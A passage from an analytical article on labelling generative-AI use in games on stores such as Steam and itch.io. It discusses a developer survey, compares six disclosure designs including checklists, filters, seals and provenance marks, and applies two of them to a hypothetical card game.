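The small share of AI users in the sample can't explain the support for labels. Only 21.9% of respondents used AI, which could have inflated support, since people who don't use AI lose nothing by demanding disclosure from those who do. But at most 11.6% of respondents did not support mandatory disclosure. Even if all of them used AI, 47% of AI users still supported it. If AI users had made up 40% of the sample, as in the Game Developers Conference's November figure, support would have been at least 79%. This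 calculation doesn't correct for people with strong views being more likely to answer.

Respondents were less united on how much developers should declare. When asked whether Valve is right to limit its rule to content that players consume and leave out efficiency tools, 48.7% said no, 32.1% said yes and 19.2% were unsure. Because 88.4% supported compulsory disclosure of "any" use, at least a fifth of respondents must have supported it and also agreed with Valve's limit. They may not have taken "any" literally. The survey is therefore strong evidence that respondents want a compulsory label, but weaker evidence that they want it to cover every chatbot query.

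Of the respondents, 76.8% said they would disclose AI use on their own game's Steam page even if they had used it only for concepts or efficiency. People who don't use AI can easily promise this. One respondent predicted that players would soon stop caring and that developers would then stop disclosing.

About two-thirds wanted the label to give more than a simple yes or no, with 51.9% preferring a checklist showing how the studio used AI and 13.7% a full and detailed statement. Another 28.4% preferred the simple yes or no.

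### Six designs compared

Stores could combine several of these designs. Steam already adds a free-form description to a yes-or-no notice.

| Design | What the buyer learns | What it costs | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no notice | Whether the game has any AI content | One answer per game | Answer no |
| Notice by asset type | Which parts AI made | Records for each type, including contractors' work | Leave out a type |
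| Measure of extent | How much of each part AI made | An agreed unit, and a count | Add trivial human-made assets to lower the share |
| Search filter | Nothing new, but the buyer can hide or find many games at once | Development work for the store; lost visibility for labelled games | Give a false answer or none |
| Voluntary "no AI" seal | That the studio claims to have used no AI | Inspection of working files, if buyers are to trust it | Claim it falsely, or define AI narrowly |
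| Provenance marking | Which tool made or edited a file, if the mark survives | Software that reads and preserves the marks | Strip the mark, or use a generator that adds none |

A notice that lists AI use by asset type adds the most information for the least work. A developer who writes an honest description for Steam already has to know which parts AI made. Ticking boxes is quicker than writing a description, and a store can turn the boxes into search options, which is hard to do with free text. The main weakness is that a developer would tick the same box for one AI-generated texture as for a thousand.

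Stating how much of a game AI made would fix this if developers could agree on what to count. Suppose a card game has 120 cards drawn by an image generator and 30 town backgrounds painted by an illustrator, so AI made 80% of its pictures. If the studio adds 100 hand-drawn coins and pebbles, the figure falls to 48%, although the cards are the same. Counting by screen time would be fairer but much harder. Broad answers for each asset type, such as "a few", "most" or "all", would be less precise but less tempting to manipulate.

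Steam users have asked for a filter that excludes AI-labelled games, according to 松本, and others have built substitutes. SteamDB added one in 2025 (VGC, *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year*). In June 2026 the developer of the browser extension AI warning for Steam added an option to hide or blur labelled games in Steam's search results (PlayGround.ru, *Расширение AI warning for Steam получило функцию скрытия игр с генеративным ИИ*, 2026). itch.io then added its own filter in November, and Washenko (2026) suggested in *Itch.io adds a filter for games with gen AI disclosures* that Steam should be next.

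A filter saves buyers from reading every page, but it hurts labelled games more than a notice does. A buyer who sees a notice may still like the trailer and buy the game, but a filter hides the game entirely. Developers would therefore have more reason to lie about using AI. Filtering by asset type would reduce the harm, because players who dislike AI voices could avoid them without also hiding games with AI translations.

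A voluntary seal for games made without AI shifts the work of labelling to studios that have a reason to do it, and studios that used AI can stay silent without lying. The nearest existing example, itch.io's "No AI" tag, relies on the developer's word. A more trustworthy seal would need someone to inspect sketches, recordings and project files, and small studios might struggle to pay for that. Its organisers would also have to decide whether a few lines of chatbot code, like those in *Big Walk*, disqualify a game. If most eligible studios took part, buyers would start to treat a missing seal as a sign of AI use, which would be unfair to a studio that couldn't afford the inspection.

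Provenance marking doesn't depend on the developer's memory, so it could help honest studios that buy assets from others. A store could scan uploaded files for marks and ask the developer about any it finds. Whether or not it found marks, the scan wouldn't show how much AI the studio had used.

### A yes-or-no label on half of new games

A yes-or-no label becomes harder to use as more games carry it, although in one sense it is most informative when half of them do, because buyers are then least able to guess the answer. A player who avoided every labelled game in 2024 gave up about one new release in eight. In November 2026 the same player would have given up more than half, including games whose only AI content was a store banner. Many players will probably respond by ignoring the label, which would reduce the hostility Sweeney complains about but also leave buyers less informed.

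A missing label also becomes a less reliable sign that a game has no AI content, even if developers are as honest as before. The table uses an invented rate: one in five developers whose games contain AI content hides it. The last row shows a possible future.

| New games with a label | New games with AI content | Unlabelled games that contain AI content |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (2024) | 15% | 3% |
| 22% (2025) | 28% | 7% |
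| 53% (November 2026) | 66% | 28% |
| 72% (possible future) | 90% | 64% |

The unlabelled group gets worse because it contains fewer games without AI and more games that hide their AI use. In the last row, a buyer who picks an unlabelled game to avoid AI gets AI content nearly two times in three. A more detailed notice would not solve this, because a developer who hides all AI use would leave every box empty. Buyers could rely on a "no AI" claim only if there were checks or a verified seal.

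### Two designs applied to *Ferryman's Hand*

A yes-or-no label on the page for *Ferryman's Hand* would show only that the game contains AI-generated content. The label would be the same if the studio had hired an illustrator for every card, paid translators, written all the ferryman's lines and used AI for one menu icon.

With a checklist, the studio would tick pictures, translation and live-generated dialogue. It would leave original writing unticked because it wrote the English text itself. The store could then ask whether a person proofread the translation and whether any feature needs an online AI service. The table shows how each design would serve four possible buyers.

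| Buyer | With a yes-or-no notice | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids all AI content | Can decide | Can decide |
| Objects to AI art but accepts AI translation | Has to guess | Learns that AI made pictures |
| Wants readable German text | Has to guess | Learns that AI translated it and nobody proofread it |
| Enjoys talking to AI characters | May never find the game | Can search for live-generated dialogue |

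The studio would gain the last buyer, whereas a bare notice can only lose it sales. The checklist also shows that the studio did its own writing. It doesn't show the illustrator's work on the town backgrounds, because the cards already fill the box for pictures, but the studio could mention the backgrounds in a short text field.

Store reviewers could confirm the live dialogue by typing a question to the ferryman, but they would have no such test for the proofreading. If the studio falsely claimed that a translator had checked the German text, German players would probably be the first to notice, after buying the game.
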